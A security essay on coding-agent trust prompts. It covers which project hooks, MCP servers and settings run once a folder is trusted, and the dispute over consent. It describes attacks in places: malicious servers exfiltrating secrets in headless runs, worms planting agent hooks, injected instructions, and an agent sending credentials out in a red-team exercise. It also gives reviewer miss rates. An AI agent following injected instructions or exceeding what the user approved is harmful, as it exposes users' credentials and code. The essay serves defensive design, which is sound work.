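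## How much one "trust this folder" answer authorises

An approval can permit more than the user realises, even if it comes before any of the content runs and the content never changes. After the user answers yes to a single trust prompt about a folder, the agent may start several programs before the user types anything.

### What can start before the first request

Once the user trusts a folder, a coding agent typically takes these steps, although the order varies between agents:

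1. It applies the project's settings, including environment variables and rules that let the agent act without asking.
2. It runs any hooks set for the start of a session.
3. It starts the project's MCP servers.
4. It runs Git and other tools to collect information about the project.
5. It gives the model the project's instruction files and the servers' tool descriptions.

None of these steps depends on the model's output. In August 2026, Datadog Security Labs found ways to run a project's code during this period without using a hook in two agents, Codex and Claude Code. Codex starts a project's MCP servers without the review that hooks get. In Claude Code, a project's environment settings could make one of the agent's automatic Git queries run a program stored in the project. Both methods worked without a response from the model or a prompt about a command.

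Of these steps, Codex asks a second question only about hooks, and Claude Code only about servers. An attacker who knows which agent the victim uses can pick the step that has no second question.

Suppose a project defines two hooks, three servers and ten rules that allow actions. An agent that asked about each entry would ask 15 questions. With a single trust prompt, the user answers only one, and the agent can then take the actions the ten rules allow without asking again for the rest of the session. The answer also lasts beyond that session. In a Git project, Anthropic applies it to the whole repository, except for any separate repositories inside it.

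According to Google, when Gemini CLI is connected to a code editor, it first checks the editor's trust setting for the folder, which overrides Gemini CLI's own saved list. A developer who trusted a project last year so that the editor could run its tests may therefore also have trusted it for an agent installed this year.

The scope condition can express the problem for a whole session. Let allowed(a) be the kinds of effect that the tool permits after the answer a without asking again. As before, told(a) is what the prompt told the user that a yes would allow. Scope then requires

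allowed(a) ⊆ told(a)

A toolmaker can meet this condition by permitting less once the user trusts the folder, as Codex does with its hook review, or by explaining more beforehand, as Gemini CLI does by listing the project's contents.

### What four prompts told the user

*TrustFall*, published in May 2026 by the AI security company Adversa AI, compared the trust prompts of four command-line agents. In all four, a malicious project could start its own MCP server as soon as the user accepted the prompt. The server ran with all the user's rights and no sandbox, so it could read passwords, keys and the source code of other projects.

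| Agent | Did the prompt mention MCP servers? | Did it list them? | Default answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes, by name | Trust |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Trust |
| Claude Code | No | No | Trust |
| Copilot CLI | No | No | Trust |

Gemini CLI's prompt gave a careful reader the most information, including a list of servers. But whoever writes the project names the servers, so an attacker can give a malicious server the name of a common tool. Many users would never have seen the list, because Google leaves the feature off by default.

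Adversa told SecurityWeek that all four prompts had yes already selected, so pressing Enter once was enough to accept any of them. The default matters most for people who press Enter out of habit. A default of no would protect them, but would add a keystroke whenever someone opens a familiar project for the first time.

Adversa compared what the prompts displayed but did not test how people understood them. The comparison is good evidence that two prompts left out something important, but it doesn't show how many users would have answered differently with more information.

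Adversa reported its findings privately, and only to Anthropic. It tested the other three agents, from GitHub, Google and Cursor, after Anthropic had replied, and decided it could not report a shared convention to each company as a vulnerability.

### How Claude Code's wording changed

Anthropic had already reworded its trust prompt in version 1.0.87, because the old question didn't make clear that answering yes let Claude Code execute files. GitLab dates the advisory about the old wording to 3 September 2025. The advisory has a severity score of 8.8 out of 10, slightly higher than the score for the startup flaw that let code run before the user answered.

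Before version 2.1, the prompt also included a warning that the project's list of MCP servers could run code. According to Adversa, users had three choices: trust everything, trust the folder with its servers turned off, or refuse. Version 2.1 removed the warning and the middle choice. The new prompt contains the question "Is this a project you created or one you trust?" and a notice that Claude Code will be able to "read, edit, and execute files here".

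That wording covers the point in the 2025 advisory, since it mentions executing files. It is still misleading about what the program can reach, because "here" suggests that the effects stay in the folder, whereas a server or hook can open any file the user can. A reader could also reasonably assume that Claude Code will execute files only when asked, not as soon as the prompt closes.

Anthropic has since restored some of the detail. By the end of October 2026, the trust prompt listed the rules and extra folders that a project would grant. If the user moved a running session to an untrusted folder, the prompt also listed hooks and helper commands. Claude Code can evidently collect this information before the user answers, so it is harder to explain why Anthropic's description of the ordinary startup prompt doesn't mention hooks.

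The project's servers have a separate approval prompt, but Adversa found that in version 2.1.129 a project's own settings could approve them in advance, so the user did not see that prompt. In September 2026, Anthropic's documentation still mentioned server approvals stored in the project and linked them to the user's answer to the folder trust question.

### The dispute over consent

Anthropic declined Adversa's report as outside its threat model, the set of dangers that a product's security is meant to cover. Adversa published a summary of the company's reasoning, which amounts to three premises:

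1. The trust prompt is the security boundary for everything in a project's configuration.
2. A user who answers yes consents to all of that configuration.
3. If code runs with the user's consent, the tool is working as designed.

On this view, the 2025 startup flaw was a vulnerability because the code ran before the user answered the trust prompt, but starting a server after the user agrees is not a vulnerability.

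Adversa accepts the first premise and says that Anthropic gets to define the boundary, but objects to the second. It argues that a reasonable user takes "trust this folder" to mean trusting the code inside, and doesn't expect that code to start silently with access to everything outside the folder. In its view, the user did not consent to this, because consent requires disclosure and the prompt did not disclose it.

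To resist that argument, Anthropic would have to deny that consent requires disclosure or argue that the prompt disclosed enough. The first would be hard to reconcile with its 2025 advisory, in which it treated an unclear warning as a vulnerability even though users had answered yes. The second is the better reply, because the current prompt mentions executing files, but it omits that they run immediately and can access things outside the folder.

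The second premise is also too broad to describe how Claude Code now works. Anthropic's *Settings reference* lists settings that Claude Code ignores in any project, trusted or not. For example, a project can't change the labels in the model menu or reassign the user's keys, but its hooks can start a program with access to all the user's files. Since September, Claude Code has also ignored a project's choice of the most permissive mode.

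Adversa had found a similar mismatch in May. At that time, a project that set the most permissive mode triggered a separate red warning that defaulted to "No, exit", but a project that approved its own servers triggered no further warning. Adversa considers the servers more dangerous because they start whether or not the model takes any action. Anthropic replied that the two settings affect different parts of the product and that the red warning was an additional layer of defence. That explains why a missing warning need not count as a breach of the boundary, but not why the server setting had no such warning.

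Datadog Security Labs points out that users cannot review every file that might matter, a problem that better wording wouldn't solve. A project can start code through hooks, skills, servers, editor tasks, container settings, environment variables, the startup files of programming languages, and ordinary programs. A user who carefully checks seven of these is still unprotected against an attacker who uses the eighth. Datadog supplies a search that finds many of the relevant settings, but warns that an empty result doesn't show a project is safe.

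This challenges an assumption behind Anthropic's second premise, that the user can judge whether to trust the folder. People often want an agent's help because they don't know the code, and a tool with no restricted mode can't help them if they answer no. That weakens one reply Anthropic could make, that anyone who can't judge should say no.

Datadog and Anthropic agree in practice on what answering yes permits. Datadog advises users to treat trusting a project as equivalent to running its setup script, and to open unfamiliar projects in a disposable environment without sensitive credentials. This is sound advice, but the prompt doesn't include it, so a user would need to have read it elsewhere.

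Other companies have accepted some related reports and rejected others. Cursor issued a fix when Check Point showed that one approved server could replace another under the same name. Google and OpenAI, like Anthropic, closed Mindgard's reports about settings that change after the user trusts a folder. In the GhostApproval case, where prompts named the wrong file, Amazon, Google and Cursor accepted the report as a vulnerability and Anthropic did not. Companies seem more willing to accept reports of flaws in a specific approval than in the general trust answer, probably because a researcher can show that a specific prompt is false.

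The critics have the stronger case on consent. Anthropic is right that a program starting after an uninformative prompt is a different fault from one starting before any prompt, and a company can reasonably handle the two separately. But the first is still a fault of scope, and it is easy to reduce, since the old prompt had the warning and the option to turn servers off.

Adversa wants Anthropic to go further by making Claude Code ignore server approvals in a project's own files and show a separate prompt for each new server, with "no" as the default. People on teams that rely on shared servers could approve them once in their personal settings. Organisations can already turn off a project's advance approvals on all their machines through central settings that no project can override. Adversa's technology chief, Alex Polyakov, said in Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise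 four AI coding tools* that the company rarely sees anyone do so.

### Fake job interviews

Attackers have used the trust answer against real developers without relying on a flaw in the prompt. Microsoft's *Contagious Interview* (2026) describes a campaign active since at least December 2022, in which attackers pose as recruiters from cryptocurrency trading firms or AI companies. They contact a software developer, hold technical discussions, and then set a coding exercise as a downloadable project.

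At first, the victims had to run a package themselves. In more recent cases, the attack went like this:

1. The developer downloads the project and opens it in VS Code.
2. The editor asks whether the developer trusts the project's author.
3. The developer answers yes.
4. VS Code automatically runs a task defined in the project.
5. The task downloads a program that gives the attackers remote access to the computer.

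The editor ran nothing until the developer had answered the prompt, and what it then ran was the project the developer had approved, since the attackers had no need to change it afterwards. They concentrated on persuading the developer to trust the folder. Job applicants want to make a good impression and are often short of time, and they may think that refusing to open the exercise would end their application.

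The attackers then searched for passwords, cloud credentials, signing keys and cryptocurrency wallets. They also took screenshots and recorded the clipboard. A developer's computer often gives access to an employer's source code and release systems, so an attack on a developer applying for a new job can also expose their current employer. Microsoft found recent victims at business software providers and at media and communications firms, but did not say how many.

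VS Code's restricted mode would have let an applicant read the exercise safely, but probably not complete it, because most coding exercises require running code. Microsoft recommends doing them in a separate environment, such as a virtual machine that the applicant deletes afterwards, and not on a work computer. This protects the applicant even if they choose to trust the folder, because the environment contains nothing valuable for the attackers to take. Microsoft also tells developers to be suspicious of instructions to trust an unknown author.

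Trend Micro studied a fake-interview campaign that spread beyond its original victims. When a victim saved the project to a shared repository, the saved files included the malicious editor settings, so the next developer to open and trust the project could also run the task in those settings. Attackers with access to a victim's computer also added code to the victim's other repositories and altered the commit history to hide the change.

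By late March 2026, Trend Micro had found more than 750 infected repositories and over 500 malicious task configurations, according to VPN Central's *Void Dokkaebi uses fake job interviews to spread malware through code repositories*. Those figures count copies of the code, so they don't show how many developers answered yes to the trust prompt.

This kind of spread weakens the usual argument for a trust prompt, that users know where a folder came from even if the tool doesn't. A developer who receives an infected project from a colleague knows where it came from and has good reason to trust that person, but the colleague may not know that the project contains the task.

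### Worms that planted automatic commands

In 2026, worms began to write settings for coding agents as well as for editors. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* examined one called Miasma, which had affected 121 repositories by early June. Miasma searched for cloud, npm and GitHub credentials, then uploaded them to public repositories the attackers had created.

Miasma made its changes look like routine maintenance. In one open-source project, a commit presented as an automatic update of the project's libraries added six files, five of which existed only to start the sixth. Across the campaign, SafeDep found that the worm had used the settings of seven tools:

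| Kind of tool | Tools whose settings the worm used |
|---|---|
| Coding agents | Claude Code, Gemini CLI |
| Code editors | VS Code, Cursor |
| Package managers | npm, Composer, Bundler |

The attackers didn't need to know which tool a developer preferred. Some of the settings took effect when the developer opened the folder or started a session, usually after a trust prompt, and others when the developer installed the project's libraries or ran its tests. A developer who refused to trust the folder in an editor could still have run the program later by installing the libraries.

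The trust prompt was of little use here even to people who read it. The projects were genuine and their maintainers had done nothing to damage their reputations, so a developer who checked who wrote the project would have had good reason to say yes. Anyone who had trusted the folder before the worm arrived might have seen no prompt at all, because tools usually keep a saved answer after an update. A prompt that listed the new command would have given them a chance to notice it, provided the tool showed the prompt again after the change.

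SafeDep sells software that blocks malicious packages and, like Trend Micro, counted repositories rather than infected computers. The three npm packages that added session-start hooks to Claude Code's settings show that Miasma was not the only case. Together, these cases show that attackers regard agent settings as a practical way to run code, but they don't show how often this succeeds compared with ordinary malicious packages.

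### Runs with nobody to ask

In a headless run, the agent can't ask whether to trust the folder, so it must assume an answer. If it assumes no, automated jobs that rely on the project's settings stop working. If it assumes yes, it may run a stranger's code that nobody has approved.

Claude Code does some of each. In a folder that nobody has trusted, it treats a project's contents as follows, according to Anthropic's documentation from autumn 2026:

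| What the project contains | What Claude Code does in a headless run |
|---|---|
| MCP servers in the project's shared list | Starts them without asking |
| Hooks in the project's settings | Runs them unless whoever starts the run has excluded them |
| Rules that allow actions | Ignores them and prints a warning |
| Additional plugin marketplaces | Ignores them without a message |

This division is strange if the aim is to limit danger, because a rule that allows an action has no effect until the model tries that action, whereas a server or hook can start a program at once. Anthropic may have kept the servers and hooks working because existing automated jobs depend on them.

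Anthropic tells users to decide what a project may run before starting a headless run in a repository they didn't write. They can exclude the project's settings, or use a reduced mode that ignores the project's hooks and servers. The reduced mode still applies the project's environment variables and some of its helper commands, so excluding the settings is safer.

In some newer cases, Claude Code treats a folder as untrusted unless the user has said otherwise. It checks trust before starting a background session, which works on a task while the user does something else. If the user starts the session from a terminal, the trust prompt appears first. In a script, where no prompt can appear, the command stops with an error, as the cloud review command now does if trust hasn't been declared.

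Cursor's command-line agent lets the person who starts a headless run declare the folder trusted. In a forum thread titled *--trust for interactive cursor-agent (or auto-trust new workspaces in CLI)*, a user who worked in many folders asked for the same option in ordinary sessions. Cursor replied that the request made sense but the option worked only in headless runs. That limit is sensible, because in an ordinary session someone is present to answer the trust question.

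Such a declaration can be much older than the files it covers. Suppose a developer sets up an automatic code review in January, and a stranger proposes a change in June. If the review runs in the folder containing the proposed change, the declaration from January also covers the stranger's files. This breaks identity as a saved approval does, except that nobody sees a prompt in June.

Adversa demonstrated the problem with Anthropic's official tool for running Claude Code on GitHub's build servers. In May 2026, the tool automatically enabled any MCP servers a project listed. In a test repository Adversa owned, a server added by a proposed change started during the automated run and sent out the run's environment variables, including a dummy secret the researchers had planted. The data arrived within seconds of the job starting, without anyone pressing a key.

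How much an attacker could gain this way depends on the project. By default, GitHub withholds a project's stored secrets from jobs triggered by changes that outsiders propose from their own copies, but some maintainers configure their jobs differently. Adversa recommends running Claude Code without a user only on branches whose changes someone has already reviewed, and keeping production credentials off any machine that handles unreviewed changes.

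Anthropic's consent argument is weakest when no trust prompt appears. If the prompt is the boundary, the only person who could have consented is whoever set up the job, probably without having seen the files. Anthropic can fairly say that this person chose to run an agent on other people's code. But when a proposed change adds a new server, the change's author chose that program, not the person who set up the job.

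Assuming the user trusts a folder does less harm when the run has access to very little. Claude Code's cloud sessions also start a project's servers without asking, but Anthropic runs each session in its own virtual machine, limits network access by default, and keeps the user's GitHub credentials outside the machine. A malicious server could still tamper with the code in that session. On a build server that holds signing keys, the same assumption could let an attacker publish software in the project's name.

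## Rules for ordering approval in an AI agent

Each of the four conditions for a sound approval gives agent developers a rule. Three more rules help them follow the first four and limit the harm from mistakes.

### Precedence: only inert reading before the answer

Until the user explicitly approves a project at the trust prompt, an agent should only read the project's files as data. It should not start another program, send a network request, show any of the project's text to the model, or merge any of the project's settings into its own. If the user closes the window, or the prompt crashes or times out, the agent should treat that as a no.

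This rule would have prevented the GitSpawn flaws, the leak of API keys and Claude Code's 2025 startup flaw. *How we contain Claude across products* describes three reports, which Anthropic received between mid-2025 and January 2026, of Claude Code acting on a project before the user had agreed to anything. Anthropic fixed all three by waiting for the user's answer before parsing or running project configuration. It advises other developers to treat opening a project like a request from the internet, because local files feel more trustworthy than they are. Anthropic's fix is stricter than the rule here, which allows a separate, inert parser to read the configuration before approval so that the prompt can list what the project would start.

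Developers can make it hard to write code that starts a program before approval. They can require an approval value as an input to every function that starts a program, and let only the code behind the trust prompt create that value. A programmer who calls such a function too early then has nothing to pass to it, and in many languages the code won't compile. In an existing agent, developers first have to find all those functions, which is most of the work.

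The rule makes the first start slower, since the agent can't prepare in the background. Filtering out the dangerous cases would let developers run things early, but filters have a poor record. Rashidi describes a study of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands published on GitHub. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile, depending on the kind of bypass. Those lists restrict an agent's commands rather than its Git settings, but a filter on Git settings would also depend on somebody thinking of every bad case.

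The rule does not protect a user who approves a hostile project, and a bug in the parser could still let a malicious file run code.

### Independence: records the project cannot write

An agent should decide whether to ask for approval based on the folder's real location, the user's earlier answers, and settings that belong to the user or their organisation, all kept outside the project. Claude Code broke this rule when it let a project's permission mode suppress the trust prompt, and again when it accepted a forged link to a trusted folder.

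The code that makes the decision should receive only those inputs, so a programmer can't consult a project setting by accident. The agent should resolve any links in the folder's path before it looks up the folder. Each setting should carry a label for its source, so later code can distinguish the user's choice from the project's.

The model shouldn't decide when an action needs human approval, because an agent that has read hostile text might conclude that a dangerous step needs none. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from Australia's cybersecurity agency (ASD's ACSC) and five agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, leaves that decision to system designers or operators.

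Users will see a few extra prompts, for example when they move a project to another folder. Under this rule, users can also still be persuaded to approve harmful actions. OWASP (2025), a non-profit that publishes security advice for developers, lists this among the ten main risks of agentic applications and cites cases where confident, polished explanations persuaded people. The agent's own code should therefore write the approval prompt from the action itself and clearly separate it from any explanation the model wrote.

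A program that the user has approved may also be able to change the saved answers, unless a sandbox keeps it away from them.

### Identity: approval of resolved content

An agent should follow every link and look up every name before it asks for approval, so that the approval covers the content that will run. If that content changes, the agent should ask again. Cursor's approval of servers by name and the unchecked plugin versions in Plugin4Shell both broke this rule.

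For a program that starts with the project, the agent can make a private copy, hash it, show the user what it contains, and save the hash with the user's answer. At the next start, it hashes the current version and compares the result with the saved hash. It then runs the copy it has just checked, so nobody can change the file between the check and the run.

The same method works for a single action. Teaching slides from UT Austin give the example of an agent publishing a make-up quiz for a university course. The approval covers the students' numbers, the opening and closing times, a hash of the questions, and the conditions that the quiz is unpublished and nobody has attempted it. According to the slides, a general approval such as "Approve deployment" is not enough.

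Content-bound approval causes repeat prompts, and it can't cover code that runs on someone else's computer. Anthropic notes that users can inspect a local tool and fix its version, whereas a remote MCP server can change its behaviour at any time after approval. The agent can hash the tool descriptions the server sends. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* in effect recommends this when it tells developers to pin tool definitions and detect changes. However, the server could still change what a tool does without changing its description.

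### Scope: separate questions for different powers

The prompt should list what will start, and the agent should ask separately about powers that differ in kind. Claude Code's old prompt asked about trusting files when a yes also let the agent execute them. Four kinds of power seem different enough to need separate treatment:

| Power | What the user allows | How to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Reading by the model | The project's text goes to the model and its provider | In the trust prompt |
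| Starting the project's programs | The listed hooks and servers run | In the trust prompt, with a choice for each program |
| Reaching outside the project | Programs use other files or the network | When something first needs it |
| Acting without asking | The agent stops asking about some actions | Only in the user's own settings |

This design lets a user get help with unfamiliar code by allowing the model to read the project without running any of its programs. Claude Code's prompt used to have a similar middle option.

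Toolmakers can easily misjudge how much a permission allows. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, let programs in its sandbox contact Anthropic's service because the product needs it. Anthropic learned from an outside report that instructions in a malicious file could make Claude upload the user's files to an attacker's account on that service. The network filter let the files through because the service's address was on its approved list. Anthropic now accepts only requests that carry the session's own credential, and it treats approving an address as allowing everything the service there offers.

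Permissions can also last too long. Rashidi describes a system called PORTICO that gives an agent a time-limited permission for each part of a task and withdraws it when that part ends. This prevents an agent that needed to edit a file for one part from still having permission to edit it later, but somebody has to define where each part begins and ends.

More detailed prompts take longer to read, and they still can't reveal what a program will really do.

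### One checkpoint for every effect

Developers can follow all four rules in one part of an agent and forget them in another, as seems to have happened with Claude Code's cloud review command. A safer design lets only one small component start programs, open connections and write files, and the rest of the agent has to send it requests. This design is close to Anderson's 1972 reference monitor.

Let A be the set of approvals the user has given so far. For each requested effect e, the component allows e only if

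there is an a ∈ A with hash(content(e)) = hash(content(a)) and kind(e) ∈ told(a)

This test enforces three of the conditions. Identity and scope appear in the formula, and precedence follows because an approval isn't in A until the user gives it. Independence depends on who can add to A, so only the prompt's code should be able to write to it.

The component has to run the test for every effect. ASD's ACSC warns about systems that check permissions only once, at startup, because an attacker can then exploit an old "allow" decision. In one of its scenarios, a customer support agent gets broad access when it starts. An attacker later takes over a scheduling component, and the agent keeps relying on its saved permissions and opens sensitive account functions. The agencies recommend checking each request in one central place.

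Some experimental evidence supports checking before each action. Rashidi reports that the Open Agent Passport, a system that applies its policy before every tool call, cut attackers' success rate from 74.6% to 0% under a strict policy. That result assumes the attacker can't tamper with the system.

Each check adds a small delay, and a fault in the checkpoint can stop the whole agent. The larger limitation is that a running program's actions don't go through the checkpoint. In Claude Code's manual mode, for example, the agent asks before its file tools write outside the project, but Anthropic acknowledges that a shell command the user has approved can write anywhere the user can. Only a sandbox can limit what such a program does after it starts.

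### A sandbox for the period before the answer

The code that runs before the trust prompt needs a sandbox as much as the model's commands do, because many of the ordering flaws occurred in that code.

An agent can start a small process to read the project's files. Before opening the project, this process gives up its rights to write files, use the network, start other programs and see the user's credentials. It returns a plain list of what it found and exits. If a developer later adds a Git call to this process by mistake, the operating system refuses to start Git, so the new feature fails the first time the developer tries it. Without these restrictions, the feature would work and the security flaw could go unnoticed for months.

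According to Anthropic, Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts shell commands, but hooks, MCP servers and the built-in file tools run directly on the user's computer. To restrict those as well, users have to run all of Claude Code in a container or a virtual machine. Turning on the built-in sandbox would therefore not have contained a malicious hook that ran before the prompt.

Building such a reader for Windows, macOS and Linux takes work, because each system has its own way of restricting a process. Developers should use those existing mechanisms where they can. Anthropic found that the standard isolation software in its products held up well, and that the failures were in parts it had built itself, such as the network filter in Claude Cowork.

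A sandboxed reader can still return a misleading list if a malicious file exploits a bug in the reader. Its sandbox also protects the user only until they answer the approval prompt, so approved programs need their own sandbox.

### Testing the order automatically

A later release can undo an ordering fix, as happened in 2026 when Claude Code's early Git query came back. A marker project helps catch this. In this harmless test project, every setting that can specify a program points to one that only records that it ran. An automated test opens the project in each new version of the agent and fails the build if anything in it runs before approval.

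| What the test does | What must happen | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the prompt unanswered for a minute | No marker runs | Precedence |
| Answers no, or closes the window | No marker runs | Precedence |
| Adds a setting that tries to suppress the prompt | The same prompt appears | Independence |
| Changes an approved marker between sessions | The agent asks again | Identity |
| Approves some of the markers | Those markers run and the others don't | Scope |

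The last test also confirms that the markers work. A broken marker would never run, so the first two tests would pass whatever the agent did.

The marked-file test in *The Repo Shouldn't Get to Vote on Its Own Trust* fails the build if anything is read before approval, so it doesn't suit an agent that lists a project's contents for the user. A looser test that fails only when something runs before approval allows files to be read without being run, and still catches the flaws that matter most.

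The markers cover only the settings somebody thought of, so the test should also keep a log like Nizry's of every program the agent starts, and of every connection it opens. Developers should run the tests on every operating system and for every way of starting the agent, including review commands and headless runs. The tests add a few minutes to each build, and somebody has to add a marker whenever the agent gains a new kind of setting.

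### A complete startup sequence

Suppose a developer downloads a project from a stranger and opens it in an imaginary agent called Larch. The project contains a hook, two MCP servers and an instruction file, and one of its settings would turn off Larch's approval prompts.

| Step | What happens | State of trust | Effects the project may have |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Larch loads the user's and organisation's settings and the saved approvals | Unknown | None |
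| 2 | It resolves the folder's real location and finds no approval for it | Untrusted | None |
| 3 | A sandboxed reader lists the hook, the servers, the instruction file and the setting | Untrusted | None, only inert reading |
| 4 | Larch copies and hashes the listed items, then shows the trust prompt | Untrusted | None |
| 5 | The developer approves the hook, the instruction file and one server | Partly trusted | None until Larch has saved the answer |
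| 6 | Larch saves the answer and the hashes outside the project | Partly trusted | Only the approved items |
| 7 | It ignores the setting that would turn off prompts | Partly trusted | No change to how Larch asks |
| 8 | It checks the hashes again, then starts the hook and the server in a sandbox | Partly trusted | Two programs run within the sandbox's limits |
| 9 | It shows the server's tool descriptions and asks whether the model may read them | Partly trusted | No new effects |
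| 10 | The developer says yes, and the model receives the descriptions and the instruction file | Partly trusted | Text may influence the model |
| 11 | Larch asks Git for the changed files, with Git's dangerous settings filtered out | Partly trusted | No new effects |
| 12 | The developer types a first request | Partly trusted | Each action the model proposes goes through the checkpoint |

The developer answers two questions. When they reopen the project the next day, Larch repeats the first three steps and hashes the items again. If the hashes match the saved approvals and the server's tool descriptions haven't changed, Larch starts the approved programs without a prompt. If an update has changed the hook, Larch shows only the changed lines and keeps the server's existing approval.

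If the developer refuses everything at step 5, they can still browse the files. They could also let the model read the project and ask it whether the code looks safe, as long as it has no tools that change files, start programs or send requests. The project's text might mislead the model, so its answer shouldn't count as approval.

### The same agent with nobody present

A headless run needs its answers in advance. Whoever sets up the run writes a policy and stores it outside the project. The policy names the project, the hashes of the programs that may start, and what those programs may reach. The run then goes like this:

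1. Larch loads the policy. The project is still untrusted, and if there is no policy, the run stops with an error.
2. The sandboxed reader lists and hashes the project's startup items. None of them may have any effect yet.
3. Larch compares the hashes with the policy. Items that match are now approved, and everything else stays off.
4. If the job needs an item that the policy doesn't cover, Larch stops and names the item in the error message.
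5. Larch starts the approved items in a temporary container that holds only the credentials the job requires.
6. The model works on the task. Larch refuses any action that would require a person's approval, and ends the run if the refusals continue.

Claude Code has a similar stopping rule when a second model reviews its actions. If that model refuses three actions in a row or 20 in total, Claude Code asks the user, but a headless run ends instead, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

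With this policy, an approval from January wouldn't cover a server that a stranger adds in June, because the new server's hash isn't on the list. But ordinary changes to a hook also break the job until somebody updates the policy. A busy team may respond by approving everything, which would make the policy useless. Rashidi found that every enforcement method in the 39 surveyed papers assumes that whoever writes the policy is honest. Rashidi also found that the papers don't deal with mistakes in the policy.

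### The objection from approval fatigue

More prompts may lead people to approve without reading. Anthropic reported early in 2026 that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 97%. These figures don't prove carelessness, because most of the commands were probably harmless and a careful person would have approved them too.

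A controlled study that Anthropic published in August 2026 is better evidence. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no harmful effect. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

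The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users, but they knew somebody was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic also used the study to justify a new default in its own product. Even so, these limitations don't easily explain the fall from 17% to 5%, which suggests that each extra prompt makes later ones less useful.

Many users also turn off some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. About 5% allowed every command, and another 43% allowed programs such as Python that can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off.

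The objection is therefore strong against asking before every action, but weaker against the rules above, which require few prompts. Suppose that in a month a developer opens four unfamiliar projects, answers two prompts about each, and answers two more when approved items change. The total is ten prompts a month, whereas Anthropic estimates that developers face dozens or hundreds of permission decisions a day.

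A sandbox removes many of the remaining prompts, because the agent doesn't need permission for actions that can't do much harm. Anthropic reported in 2025 that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. The prompts left would mostly be about actions that go beyond the sandbox. Anthropic's employees probably know the tool better than most people, so other users may see a smaller reduction.

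People may also pay more attention to some questions than to others. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject a plan because they dislike the approach, so the difference doesn't directly measure attention to security, but it does suggest that people don't click yes to everything. Anthropic gave no figures for the trust prompt, the most important question at startup, so it isn't clear how carefully users answer it.

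Some people can't judge an approval prompt however carefully they read it. Anthropic expects users of Claude Code, but not of Claude Cowork, to understand shell commands, so Cowork runs code in a virtual machine. For everyone else, risky features should stay off by default, as Microsoft eventually decided for AutoRun and Office macros.

### Automated reviewers and their error rates

In Claude Code's auto mode, a model reviews actions in place of the user. A quick first check flags anything suspicious, and a slower second check assesses whether the flagged action is dangerous. Anthropic tested this reviewer on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees, and it wrongly blocked 0.4%.

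The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic left these out so that neither the agent's arguments nor text in a hostile file could lead the reviewer to a bad decision. This applies the independence rule to a model. One drawback is that the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up a file or server name or invented it.

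The reviewer's miss rate depends heavily on the test. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the reviewer with synthetic cases, then did so again after Anthropic had improved it. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test with deliberately ambiguous tasks.

| Test | Size | Dangerous actions missed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions that went beyond what employees had asked for | 52 actions | 17% | Anthropic |
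| Synthetic attempts to send data out | 1,000 attempts | 5.7% | Anthropic |
| Dangerous commands in the study of testers | 1,053 commands | 11% | Anthropic |
| Apollo's attacks, after the improvements | Not given | 7% | Anthropic |
| Ambiguous requests about running software systems | 128 scenarios | 81% | Machine Heart |

The 17% is uncertain because it comes from only 52 actions. If those were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, it could treat a request to tidy up a proposed change as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Misjudging how far the user's permission extended may explain why the reviewer did so badly on ambiguous requests.

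Machine Heart reports that many risky changes in the outside test never reached the reviewer, because auto mode allows edits to files inside the project without a review. A checkpoint that every effect must pass would at least send edits to files that other software acts on for review.

In the study of testers, the reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands. People blocked only six that it had allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. Such a small gain is a weak reason to have a tired person approve routine commands. This result doesn't apply to a careful expert reviewing one important change, and Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

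OpenAI has a similar mode for Codex, called Auto-review. In July 2026, Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic had hired, tried 72 attacks ten times each, hiding instructions in content the agents read. With Auto-review on, 5.83% of the attempts succeeded against Codex, compared with 19.03% when Codex had full access and no reviewer. None succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against them with no reviewer at all, so that result was mostly due to the models themselves. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review soon afterwards.

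These reviewers can't replace the trust prompt. They examine actions that the model proposes, but a project's hooks, its servers and the agent's own Git queries start without the model. A reviewer also has no information about whether a folder came from a colleague or a stranger.

It also can't help much when the user unknowingly passes on an attacker's request. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher persuaded an employee to give Claude Code malicious instructions that looked like routine work. Claude sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 repeated runs. Because the request appeared to be what the user wanted, Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access could have stopped the attack.

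### How the rules compare with official guidance

The six-agency guidance, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May, agrees with most of these rules. OWASP's advice is more specific to coding agents. Anthropic's engineering articles and documentation cover some points that the other two sources do not.

| Rule | ASD's ACSC | OWASP | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedence | Require approval before high-impact actions | Don't connect to MCP servers automatically without approval | Postpone parsing and running project configuration |
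| Independence | Designers or operators decide when to ask | Don't let an agent change its own instruction files without approval | Hide tool output from the automated reviewer |
| Identity | Require agents to prove they run unmodified code | Pin tool definitions and detect changes | Treat remote tools as able to change after approval |
| Scope | Give the least access a task needs | Restrict which tools an agent can use | Treat each approved address as a grant of everything it offers |
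| One checkpoint | Check each request at a central point | Validate a tool's inputs before each call | Send tool calls through proxies that enforce policy |
| Sandbox | Isolate agents and limit the damage | Use containers or virtual machines | Contain the agent first, then guide the model |

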